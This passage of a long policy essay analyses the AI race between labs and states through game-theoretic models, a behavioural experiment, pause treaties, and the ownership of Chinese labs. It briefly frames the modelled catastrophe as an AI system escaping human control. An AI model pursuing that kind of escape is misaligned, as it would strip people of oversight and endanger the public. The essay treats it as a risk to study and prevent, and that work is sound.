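where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate (how much less a lab values money that comes a month later), κ measures how much a head start helps, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three labs, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the result is 8.3% a month. Impatience accounts for 0.25 points of it, the hazard externality for 0.5 and the contest for 7.5. Under a common rule that sets one research share for all three labs, the threshold is just r, or 0.25%. So if one more month would cut the hazard by 5%, the labs would take it under a common rule, but each would refuse it in a race.

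The table shows the outcomes. The 37 months in the second row follow from Gan's formula for finishing dates.

| | Compute for research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race without the hazard externality | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Race without the contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

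Gan also gives a risk of 4.1% under a common rule, assuming that every lab spends 25% of its compute on safety. With the same safety spending, the risk for racing labs is 53.6%, not 75%. Racing labs would offset part of the extra safety by raising their research share from 50% to 75%, the most they could. Safety requirements without a speed limit, such as the audits in the White House Accord of September 2026, would therefore lower the risk in this model without slowing the race.

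The share of the risk that comes from the contest depends on whether one removes the contest or the hazard externality first, and neither order is more correct. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap to the common rule's 5.8%. Removing the hazard externality first lowers the risk to 33%, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The average of the contest's two shares is 65%. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger will accept three times as much of it for the same chance of a prize.

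These numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their compute on research, then picks the value of κ that would make them want to. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be for labs to spend that much, but not whether they do.

The results depend on the inputs. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest explains 44% of the gap on average, and the hazard externality explains more. If the risk is below about 12%, impatience and the hazard externality are enough to push labs past the assumed speed without any contest, so no value of κ fits. No value fits a takeoff period shorter than about 13 months either.

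The common rule in the table also nearly halts research, leaving it 0.06% of compute. A rule that could delay the finish by at most a year would leave a 47% chance of catastrophe. Gan chose the rule that is best for the labs' combined profits, without counting the harm a catastrophe would do to the public or the benefits the public would miss during a delay.

The comparisons are probably the more useful results. Two racing labs would put 11% of their compute into research, three would put in 50%, and four would put in the maximum of 95%. If only one of three labs slowed to the common rule's pace, its rivals would slow only to 35%, and the risk would fall to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three.

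### Why open publication doesn't end the race

The three labs in Gan's model would slow down without any rule if each published all its capability findings immediately. They would all work from the same knowledge and finish together, so none could win the prize by being faster. Publication would also remove the hazard externality. A racing lab keeps all the time it saves by speeding up but bears only a third of the added risk. With full publication, its research advances all three labs equally, so it gets a third of the benefit and bears a third of the risk. The labs would therefore choose the same pace as under the common rule.

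Gan names three ways in which real releases fall short: they come late, labs keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read them. With Gan's value of κ, the head start from even a six-month delay raises a lab's odds of beating a rival by more than half.

Chinese open-weight releases fall short in all these ways. A lab publishes a model's weights after training it, when it may already be well into work on the next one. Others can then run the model without learning everything about how the lab made it or which experiments failed. The sharing is also mostly one-way, because the leading American labs can study Chinese models while keeping their own best models closed.

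Publishing weights might still soften the race among Chinese labs, since each can build on what the others release. But if Chinese labs rush their models out, as ChinaTalk says, much of the pressure remains. American labs couldn't solve their side of the problem by sharing findings with each other unless they also kept those findings from labs abroad. Otherwise a foreign lab could use everything they published and keep its own work secret.

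Publication could also let people download an AI system, remove its safeguards and use it to do harm. Gan's result leaves out this harm because the catastrophe in the model is an AI system escaping human control.

### When labs can watch each other

In Gan's model, each lab chooses a research share and keeps it for the whole takeoff period. Real labs can speed up when a rival does, and that threat could deter both from speeding up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can choose any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing) at any moment. A safety threshold, representing progress in safety research and in society's readiness, rises at a fixed speed g, which is slower than racing. Whenever the leading firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

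Pacing here means that a firm that is ahead waits at some point for its rival and the safety threshold to catch up, and then both advance at speed g. A pattern of behaviour can last only if it is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm could do better by changing its behaviour alone.

The result depends on how fast a firm's profit grows with its own capability (α), how fast that profit shrinks as its rival's capability grows (β), and the effective hazard (λ), which summarises how dangerous it is to race from the safety threshold.

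- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing isn't.
- If λ is between that value and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing isn't.

For example, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 when α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5. When the danger is low, a firm can guarantee itself more by racing than it would earn from pacing. But if the danger is high enough, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

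In the middle range, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with λ = 0.9, in which a firm has a small lead over a rival that always races. For each unit of its current profit, the leader earns 0.3396 if it slows until the rival catches up and 0.3448 if it keeps racing. That difference of about 1.5% is enough to keep the leader racing, even though both firms would earn more if both paced.

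Cooperation is therefore more likely to survive when disaster is a serious risk, safety research moves fast, and firms care about distant profits. The firms also have to agree about the risk, which is an assumption built into the model. A lab that wrongly believed the danger was low would probably race.

Secrecy makes cooperation harder. If a firm's progress stays hidden until it releases a model, after a delay of L, a firm that secretly races gains a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival can react. With a six-month delay and pacing at half speed (g = 0.5), that lead equals three months of progress at full speed. In the middle range, pacing then lasts only if the delay is short enough, at least when the hazard can't rise too far. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators with access to a lab's internal models could shorten the delay.

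If American labs do hold their best models back for longer than Chinese labs, Chinese labs know less about their rivals' progress than American labs do. American secrecy could then be a bigger obstacle than Chinese secrecy to pacing between the two countries' labs. Fudenberg and Koh say in a footnote that their results might also apply to competition between the US and China, but their players are firms that maximise profit.

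Gan is more pessimistic about voluntary restraint, mostly because a lab in Gan's model can't punish a rival for speeding up. Fudenberg and Koh may be too optimistic, since their model has only two firms. With a dozen labs, each would have more rivals to watch, and a single lab that refused to slow down could lead the others to abandon restraint.

### An experiment on falling behind

The models assume that labs calculate their best move, but researchers have also tested how people behave in a simple race. Their game is based on a model from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), in which an unsafe developer moves s times as fast as a safe one but risks a setback with probability p. When the prize is close, the racers as a group do better by being safe if p is above 1 − 1/s, but competition leads them to be safe only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s). If unsafe development is 1.5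 times as fast, the racers end up unsafe when the risk is between 33% and 78%, even though they would be better off if all were safe.

Han and colleagues conclude that regulation helps in this middle range of risk and can do harm when the risk is lower. But they measure welfare only by the racers' own payoffs, so a government that also cared about bystanders would want stricter rules. When the prize is far away, safe developers usually prevail if the risk of a setback or of getting caught is high enough.

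Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a version of this game online. They recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished, and their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. Each person played a company racing against one other. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

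The company ahead at the end won 100 units of play money, and tied companies split the prize. But a winner who had played unsafely could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. In the 90% group, two players who always chose unsafe would each lose everything nine times out of ten.

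The experiment didn't support the researchers' preregistered predictions. People in the 60% and 90% groups chose unsafe development about equally often, and people who liked risk in a separate test were no more likely to choose it. The researchers added the 10% group later. It differed somewhat from the other two, but the paper is inconsistent about how. According to one caption, the 10% group chose unsafe development less often, but according to the regression estimates, it did so more often.

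The main findings come from analyses the researchers did afterwards. The clearest is that players responded to their rival's last move. Among players who had been safe in the previous round and were in an average position, the odds of choosing unsafe development were 80–90% higher if the rival had just chosen it. In the type of regression the researchers had registered in advance, the effect was smaller and just missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.057).

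The evidence that falling behind makes players act less safely is weaker than the title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen safe development, those who were further behind chose unsafe development more often, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The pattern disappeared or reversed for players who had just chosen unsafe development. In a simpler analysis that didn't account for previous choices, players who were ahead played slightly less safely.

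The experiment also can't measure the effect of competitive pressure, because every player had a rival and there was no comparison group developing the same technology alone. Setbacks hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the game had no hazard externality. If real labs respond to incentives as the models assume, they might be less careful than these players, since much of the damage from an accident would fall on others.

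Whether the results carry over to firms is uncertain. A lab has lawyers, investors and safety staff who could slow down a hasty response to a rival, though investors might also demand one. Players in the game saw everything their rival did, including how much risk it had taken, while a real lab often has to guess how much testing a competitor has skipped. The comparison works best for a lab whose chief executive decides when to release a model, because one person then reacts to a rival's move, as in the game.

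The results are even weaker evidence about states, which usually decide through many offices over several years. Fernández Domingos and Han told every player to act as a company, so they couldn't test whether people would behave differently as a government facing a foreign enemy. The players weren't a sample of likely decision-makers in either country, since 44% were South African and 11% Polish. The experiment is therefore some evidence that unsafe behaviour spreads from one competitor to another, but it doesn't help decide whether the AI race is between firms or states.

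## Competition between states and what it adds

A race between states can put military advantage and the survival of the regime at stake. When a company loses a race, it may go bankrupt, but its staff can find other jobs and its customers can buy from the winner. A government that loses a military race may have to accept a stronger rival's terms, and its leaders may fear losing power.

States also compete by different means than companies do. OpenAI can't lawfully hack Google's data centres or threaten to bomb them, and it can sue if Google breaks a contract. No court or regulator sits above the US and Chinese governments, so they can sabotage each other's AI projects or threaten war over them. But they can also sign a treaty that could bind every company in both countries, which no group of companies can do.

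### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, a country tries to make itself safer, its rival responds, and both end up less safe. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account in 1978. Suppose the US builds an AI system that finds weaknesses in the American power grid, so that engineers can fix them before Chinese hackers get in. The same system could find weaknesses in China's grid, and Chinese officials can't tell how the US will use it, so they build their own version and skip some tests to have it sooner. American officials take this as a sign that China is preparing an attack, and they speed up too. Both grids are now in more danger, though neither government planned an attack.

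A security dilemma can cause a race even when there is no prize to win. A state that only wants to be left alone may still race out of fear, whereas a drug company that doesn't want a patent has no reason to hurry. Reassurance is therefore more useful between states than between firms. If China could check that the American system scanned only American networks, it would have less reason to respond. A lab gains little from learning that its rival's motives are purely commercial, because the rival still wants to take its customers.

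States cannot easily reassure each other about AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI the way inspectors count planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments may therefore disagree about who is ahead, and both may enter a crisis expecting to win. A government might also fear that its rival is about to gain a permanent lead. In the past, states with that fear have sometimes started preventive wars, attacking before the rival got stronger.

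Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that this would happen over AI: leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and both countries have nuclear weapons. But they think a government might take the risk if it saw its rival's AI rapidly improving itself. They also expect a race to make war more likely in a crisis over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips. These arguments rest on history and general theory, so they identify dangers better than they show how likely each one is.

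### When catching up makes a race safer

The security dilemma explains why states might race, but not how much safety they would give up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary working paper, models how much they would give up. In the model, two states compete to be the first to successfully use a powerful new technology, such as a cyberweapon. Each has a level of knowledge from 1 to 3, and after every round it has some chance of moving up a level.

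In each round, a state can wait or deploy the technology. If it deploys, it can use the most powerful version it knows how to build or, once it reaches level 2, a weaker version it understands better. The most powerful version gives it the best chance of winning, but also the highest risk of a disaster that hits both states. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and no longer risks a disaster.

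The winner gets a payoff of 0, the loser gets −e, and a disaster gives both states −1. The variable e is enmity, which measures how much worse a state finds its rival's safe victory than its own. It ranges from 0, where the state is indifferent between the two, to 1, where the rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. Stafford and colleagues assume e is below 1, so each state would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

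An invented example shows why enmity matters. Suppose a state values winning at 0, losing at −e and a disaster at −1, where e is its enmity toward its rival. The state is behind. If it waits, it has a 20% chance of winning and otherwise loses. If it deploys now, it has a 50% chance of winning, a 30% chance of losing and a 20% chance of causing a disaster. Waiting is worth −0.8e and deploying is worth −0.3e − 0.2, so the state deploys if e is above 0.4. In the full model, more enmity never lowers the risk of disaster.

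Whether a narrower gap raises or lowers the risk depends on enmity and on how capable the laggard is. If enmity is high and the laggard has a realistic chance of winning, it gambles while it is behind. Catching up then lowers the risk, because the laggard can compete with a version it understands. If enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, it waits while it is behind and takes risks only once it draws level, so catching up raises the risk. By this reasoning, a ban on selling chips to China could lower the risk if it left China too far behind to have a chance, but raise the risk if it left China close enough to gamble.

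Safety research can also backfire in this model. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state leads. If deploying the most powerful version carries less than about a 17% chance of disaster, both states always deploy it. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard waits, and above 20% the leader waits too. So an improvement that cuts the risk of each attempt from just above 17% to just below it raises the overall chance of disaster. This matters less when enmity is high, because the states are then more likely to be using the riskiest version already.

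These are best-case results. Where the model allows several stable outcomes, Stafford and colleagues report the one with the lowest risk, and real governments might fail to coordinate on it.

### When better information raises the risk

In that model, each state always knows how advanced the other is. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study what happens when it doesn't. Each of their two states has a research capability x and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety costs performance, so a state's performance is k = x − s. The probability that state 1 wins is

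P = e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

where m is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how reliably better performance leads to victory. A state whose performance is 0.1 better than its rival's wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 99% if m is 50.

The winner then deploys the technology, which works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 minus enmity to the loser, and a disaster is worth 0 to both. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because the same cut in safety raises the chance of winning by more.

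The danger of a narrow gap is easiest to see in the extreme case where the better performer always wins and both states know each other's capability. The leader then chooses a safety level of

s = Δ/η

up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is the gap in capability and η is enmity. With enmity of 0.9 and a gap of 0.45, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster. If the gap shrinks to 0.09, the safety level falls to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90%. But if enmity were only 0.45, the original gap would be wide enough for the leader to be completely safe.

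Learning about a rival's capability can raise or lower the risk. States have less reason to compete if they discover that they are far apart in capability, but they may cut safety drastically to win if they discover that they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger unless decisiveness (m) is high. In their main example, where enmity is 0.9, public information is safer than private information when m is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. Published tests of American and Chinese models might therefore reduce the danger if a lead of a few months rarely decides the race, and increase it if such a lead usually does.

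The two models seem to disagree about close races between bitter enemies. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' extreme case, narrowing the gap never makes the race safer, because a laggard that is far behind has no chance of winning and the leader can be careful. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard can still win with a reckless attempt, and it learns how to be safer as it catches up. So whether a shrinking American lead would be dangerous depends partly on whether China could win by gambling from several months behind.

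Emery-Xu and colleagues take most of their historical evidence from the Cold War. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, hoping that the US would give up the race. American officials believed the US was behind, so it built missiles faster. In 1961, they learned that the Soviet Union had only four such missiles, compared with 40 American ones. By 1965, the US had more than 1,000. The case shows that a mistaken belief about a rival can drive an arms race. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the number of missiles doesn't show how carefully anyone built them. The paper has only one main case for each combination of information and gap, so the history illustrates the model but doesn't really test it.

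### Are races between states more dangerous?

The two models don't by themselves show that a race between states is more dangerous than one between firms. Nothing in their equations is specific to governments, so the players could equally be OpenAI and Google. The results depend on enmity, decisiveness and the gap between the players. Someone who thinks states are more dangerous, for example because they have armies, needs to show that these factors differ between states and firms.

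Enmity might even be higher between firms than between states. A firm that cares only about profit earns nothing whether a rival takes the whole market or a catastrophe destroys the industry, so its enmity is 1. Most governments would probably rather face a stronger rival than lose their population, so their enmity is below 1. In practice, a lab's executives also care about staying alive, which lowers the firm's enmity. And rulers who expect a rival's victory to end their regime may see little difference between defeat and catastrophe, which would put their enmity close to 1.

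Enmity also varies between pairs of states. Stafford and colleagues think that if the US were developing a new weapon, the UK would be unlikely to give up safety to get there first, but Russia might. The danger of a race between states therefore depends on which states are in it.

A government also has a reason for caution that a lab lacks. If its AI causes a disaster at home, the victims are its own citizens, so the hazard externality (the risk that falls on others) is probably smaller for a large state than for a company. Fewer states than labs are near the front, which may also reduce the pressure to rush, because adding rivals made every lab move faster in Gan's model of competing labs.

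But governments sometimes gamble with everyone's safety. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues on the American bomb project worked out that this was very unlikely, but some were still worried when they tested the first bomb in July 1945. Fear of a German bomb was much of the reason the project had moved so fast, but it can't fully explain the decision to go ahead with the test, since Germany had surrendered two months earlier.

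The stronger argument that a race between states is more dangerous is that it adds sabotage and war to the risk of an accident, and that no regulator can step in. Neither point shows that a state would spend less on safety than a firm.

### How much a state could win or lose

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made an influential early case that the stakes for states are extremely high. He argued that superintelligence would do the work of billions of scientists and compress decades of military progress into a few years. He compared the result to the 1991 Gulf War, when a US-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and that a few months might be enough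 if AI improved itself very quickly.

Aschenbrenner expected the advantage to hold even against nuclear weapons because, for example, better sensors could find submarines and swarms of tiny drones could disable missiles. He also feared that a dictator with superintelligence could stay in power permanently, because robot soldiers and police would not stage coups. On this view, losing the race could end a country's political system as well as its influence abroad.

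The military part of this argument depends on technology that doesn't exist, and experts disagree about it. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks nuclear powers could find countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. They also cite analysts who expect espionage to quickly erase any lead. Aschenbrenner thought poor security made it trivial for China to break into American labs, so his own argument implies that a decisive lead would be hard to keep.

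He thought a safety treaty between close rivals was fanciful. In the 1980s, the US and the Soviet Union could cut their nuclear arsenals because each kept thousands of weapons, and a cheater with a few more would have gained little. With superintelligence, he argued, a country that cheated for a few months could gain a decisive advantage. He wanted the US to get a clear lead first, then offer to share the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in China's affairs if China agreed to safety rules.

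Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a more hopeful conclusion by giving more weight to the danger of losing control of superintelligence. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. Pausing is completely safe, while racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe. Their choices depend on the capability gap, the winner's advantage (W), the cost of catastrophe (C) and the uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all. The model has four possible situations:

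- Both states pause because a catastrophe would be far worse than losing.
- Both race because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe.
- Each will pause if it trusts the other to pause, and race otherwise.
- The leader pauses, and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

A simplified version shows what a pause requires. In it, two equal states have the same chance of winning if both pause, while a state that races alone has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe and otherwise wins. A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat 1 − W and a catastrophe −C. If W is 1, each state expects 0.5 when both pause, while a state that races alone expects 0.85 − 0.15C. Racing alone is then worse if a catastrophe is more than about 2.3 times as bad as victory is good. If W is 0.7, that cutoff falls to about 1.3.

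Both cutoffs correspond to an enmity of 0.3, because enmity in this version equals W/(1 + C). In general, neither state gains by breaking a joint pause if enmity is below twice the probability that racing causes a catastrophe. A government that puts this risk at 5% will keep the pause only if its enmity is below 0.1, while one that puts it at 30% will keep the pause with enmity of up to 0.6. Pausing alone doesn't remove the danger if the rival races anyway, so even states that want a pause need some assurance that the other will pause too.

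Roussel and colleagues find that racing is most likely when the two states are nearly level. A pause becomes easier to sustain if victory brings less advantage, or if neither side is confident that superintelligence is possible. They argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, citing polls and open letters signed by researchers, but these are weak evidence of what leaders in Washington or Beijing believe. The paper hasn't been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it will be safe.

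The disagreement with Aschenbrenner is therefore mostly about enmity and the risk from racing. Aschenbrenner took that risk seriously too, and wanted a two-year lead partly so that the US could slow down for safety. But he thought governments that understood superintelligence well enough to fear it would also want it too badly to stop. Roussel and colleagues' model shows that governments might still stop if they think the risk is high enough, but it can't show whether they will think so.

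### How long an agreement to pause can last

Even two governments that both want a pause have to worry about cheating. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks when an agreement between two countries can survive this problem. Both stop research that makes AI more capable for 36 months, while safety research continues. One country starts six months behind the other. The payoffs before the cost of monitoring are:

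| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| Leader advances | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

These payoffs combine the value of surviving, the value of controlling AI, the cost of development and the chance of a catastrophe. That chance is 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both race and each gets 1.0 instead of the 2.5 it would get if both paused.

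Monitoring can change this if it reveals a secret advance in time. The response window (w) is the period in which the other country can still restart its own research and avoid losing its position. If inspectors would discover cheating at an average rate of m times a month, they catch a cheat within the window with probability 1 − e^(−mw). A country that gets caught ends up in a race worth 1.0, and one that escapes gets 3.2. Cheating doesn't pay if

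1.0 + 2.2e^(−mw) ≤ 2.5

which requires mw to be at least 0.383. With a 12-month window, m has to be about 0.032 a month. Inspectors would then catch only 32% of cheats in time, but that is enough to deter cheating because getting caught is so costly. The threat to restart is also credible, since a race is worth 1.0 to the other country and waiting is worth only 0.6.

Monitoring at intensity m lowers each country's payoff by 27m, in the same units. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will accept an intensity above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. At that intensity, monitoring deters cheating only if the response window is at least 6.9 months.

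But the window shrinks during the pause, because countries stop advancing their models but keep adding chips and data centres. As in Gan's model of competing labs, computing power doubles every six months, so the speed of research doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating after a year has as far to go as it did on the first day, but gets there faster.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (m) | Payoff after monitoring costs |
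|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Cooperation can last until month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months. By month 24, the necessary monitoring would cost so much that the countries would prefer the race, which is worth 1.0. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation can last until month 31.8, when the game stops applying because the pause is scheduled to end before a cheat could catch up. If it costs twice as much, the agreement can't start.

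These dates depend on numbers that Gan chose as illustrations, and several assumptions matter a lot:

- The leader could also cheat, and the follower always has 12 months to respond. If this window shrank as computing power grew, cooperation could end at month 12.4.
- A country can restart its research immediately. With a two-month delay, cooperation ends at month 10.9.
- Inspectors never raise a false alarm, and a country that starts cheating can't stop.
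- A follower that overtakes the paused leader has gained a decisive advantage. In Gan's own simulation, the leader would still reach the final level of AI first.
- A race carries a 40% chance of catastrophe. In Gan's wider scenario it carries 80%, and cooperation works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before that, the leader would rather keep waiting than answer a cheat by racing, so its threat isn't credible.

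Gan's result that the window shrinks is more reliable than any of the dates, since it follows from growing computing power and a fixed gap. It also partly supports Aschenbrenner's worry about close rivals. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader and was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement could start at the basic monitoring cost. But if both countries also did the same amount of safety research, which a treaty could require, cooperation could last until month 25.5. Slower growth in computing power would also keep the window open for longer, so a limit on new data centres might be as valuable as more inspections.

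### What a treaty would have to check

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes how monitoring might work. Governments would ban training above a set amount of computing power, gather large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and track the production of new chips. Controlling training is more practical than controlling finished models, because training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. A country could also hardly prove that it had deleted every copy of a model.

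The task is easier now than it may be later. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, and a small number of factories make nearly all the advanced chips. But smugglers move chips without leaving records, and governments may refuse to let foreign inspectors into military sites. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, by a factor of 3 to 60 a year according to the estimates Barnett cites. A limit that is safe when the treaty begins could therefore be too high a year later, unless the treaty also restricts research.

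A treaty can also reward compliance. *The IAEA Solution*, by Stafford and Trager, models a deal in which the laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty works partly this way, because countries that give up nuclear weapons get help with peaceful nuclear technology. For AI, the US might share medical models or safety research with China in return for a limit on training. China would then have something to lose by cheating, even if no court could punish it. The hard part would be finding discoveries that China wanted but that wouldn't help it catch up.

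## Who sets the pace in Chinese and American AI labs

In both countries, company executives seem to decide how fast the leading labs go, while the government can stop a lab, cut off something it needs or make it change course. The evidence is better for the United States, because Chinese officials can give instructions in private and companies have little reason to publicise them. But the ownership of Chinese labs, their behaviour towards each other and the known cases of official intervention still provide a good deal of evidence about who is in charge.

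### Who owns the leading Chinese labs

Liang Wenfeng, co-founder of the hedge fund High-Flyer, started DeepSeek in 2023 as an offshoot of the fund's AI research unit. High-Flyer paid for the lab until June 2026, when DeepSeek first took outside money. In November, The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026) put Liang's stake at 67.4%, down from 81.65% in June.

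The terms of DeepSeek's first funding round protected its founder Liang's control. Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang supplied about 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) raised. Outside investors such as Tencent and the battery maker CATL had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages. They got no votes and can't sell for five years. According to The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*, the only exception was the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, a state fund that bought shares directly and can vote and sell.

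ciw.news' *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote* (2026) concludes that a company doing business with DeepSeek is effectively dealing with both Liang and Beijing. This probably overstates what the state fund bought. The fund invested about 1 billion yuan in a company worth about 400 billion yuan, so it got roughly 0.25% of the shares. It had at one point planned to lead the round, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. The stake may give officials better information about the lab and an easy way to raise concerns, but it is far too small to outvote Liang.

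State investors supplied 27% of the 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) that DeepSeek raised in its second round, in October 2026, up from 2% in the first, according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. They included China Mobile, China Telecom and the insurer China Life. The 27% is their share of the money raised, not of the company. Liang's stake shrank by about a sixth between June and November. If he neither bought nor sold shares, the new shares make up about a sixth of DeepSeek, and state investors would own about 5% of it.

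Liang therefore probably makes the final decision on releases. He told investors in May 2026 that DeepSeek's only goal was to make its models more intelligent. Some investors would like it to find more ways to charge users, but those without votes can't force it to. But ownership is only indirect evidence of control, because a founder with two-thirds of the shares might still follow an official's suggestion.

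Alibaba is an older and much larger company, listed in New York and Hong Kong. A group of its senior managers has the right to nominate most of the board. It can pay for AI out of its shopping and cloud computing businesses. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan 2026) says Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years. Alibaba needs state money less than a startup does, but it also has more businesses that officials could damage. In April 2021, China's antitrust regulator fined it about $2.8 billion for how it treated merchants on its shopping sites.

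Moonshot is another young company run by its founder, Yang Zhilin, who started it in 2023 after working at Meta and Google. The Straits Times' *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* puts its value at about $50 billion and lists Alibaba, Tencent and the investment firm 5Y Capital as backers. Alibaba owns part of a company whose Kimi models compete with its own Qwen models, and Tencent is an investor in both Moonshot and DeepSeek. Owners with shares in several labs might want them to slow down together, but they would need enough votes to make that happen.

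Z.ai came out of Tsinghua University in 2019 and has traded on the Hong Kong stock exchange since January 2026. Its market value was about $95 billion in June, well above DeepSeek's at the time. State-backed investors put about $257 million into Z.ai in early 2025, before they invested in DeepSeek. Much of its current value comes from ordinary stock market investors, who may care more about the next model's sales than about national plans.

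### How hard Chinese labs compete with each other

Chinese labs compete fiercely on price. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin 2026) describes how ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model for business customers by 99% in May 2024. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent cut their own prices within days. Two years later, DeepSeek announced that a 75% cut in the price of V4-Pro would be permanent. A planner trying to build up a few strong national companies would have little reason to want these price cuts, since they leave all the companies with less money for research.

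Chinese AI companies also hire away each other's researchers. ciw.news names three who left DeepSeek: Luo Fuli for Xiaomi, Guo Daya for ByteDance and Wang Bingxuan for Tencent, which was investing in DeepSeek around the same time. According to ciw.news, these departures forced Liang to raise money. Labs keep researchers by offering them stock options, which are hard to price when no outsider has valued the company.

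Computing costs may have mattered as much. 智东西 reports that DeepSeek doubled its target during the second round, partly because advanced Nvidia chips were getting more expensive and because it wanted protection in case the AI boom collapsed. All of these explanations describe a company reacting to a market, and they hold even if no official told DeepSeek to grow.

Local governments strengthen the rivalry between Chinese labs. Lin says that more than 30 provincial governments back their own favourite AI companies, sometimes including companies from other provinces, and that Anhui justifies its spending in its AI plan by citing regional competition. State money therefore funds competition between labs. This fits Allison's model of several organisations pursuing their own goals better than the model of a single national actor.

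Price cuts and poaching are better evidence of commercial rivalry than of hurried safety testing, since a company can sell a carefully tested model at a low price. But they do show that Chinese labs watch each other closely and respond within days. Theoretical models of competing firms predict pressure to hurry under these conditions.

### What the Chinese state can do to a lab

The Chinese state can help or hinder a lab in many ways, and most of them affect what the lab can buy, sell or own.

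Public investment gives officials some influence over labs, especially weak ones. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes an $8.2 billion state fund for AI startups, on top of money from local governments. A lab with few other investors might change its plans to get some of this money. DeepSeek, by contrast, had so many willing investors in 2026 that it could make almost all of them accept non-voting shares.

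Officials can also allocate computing power. RAND describes a national network that pools public and private data centres, and vouchers that help companies pay for computing time. RAND calls some of this support wasteful, including an inefficient allocation of AI chips to companies. Vouchers probably matter more to a small startup, which has to rent its computers, than to Alibaba, which runs its own data centres.

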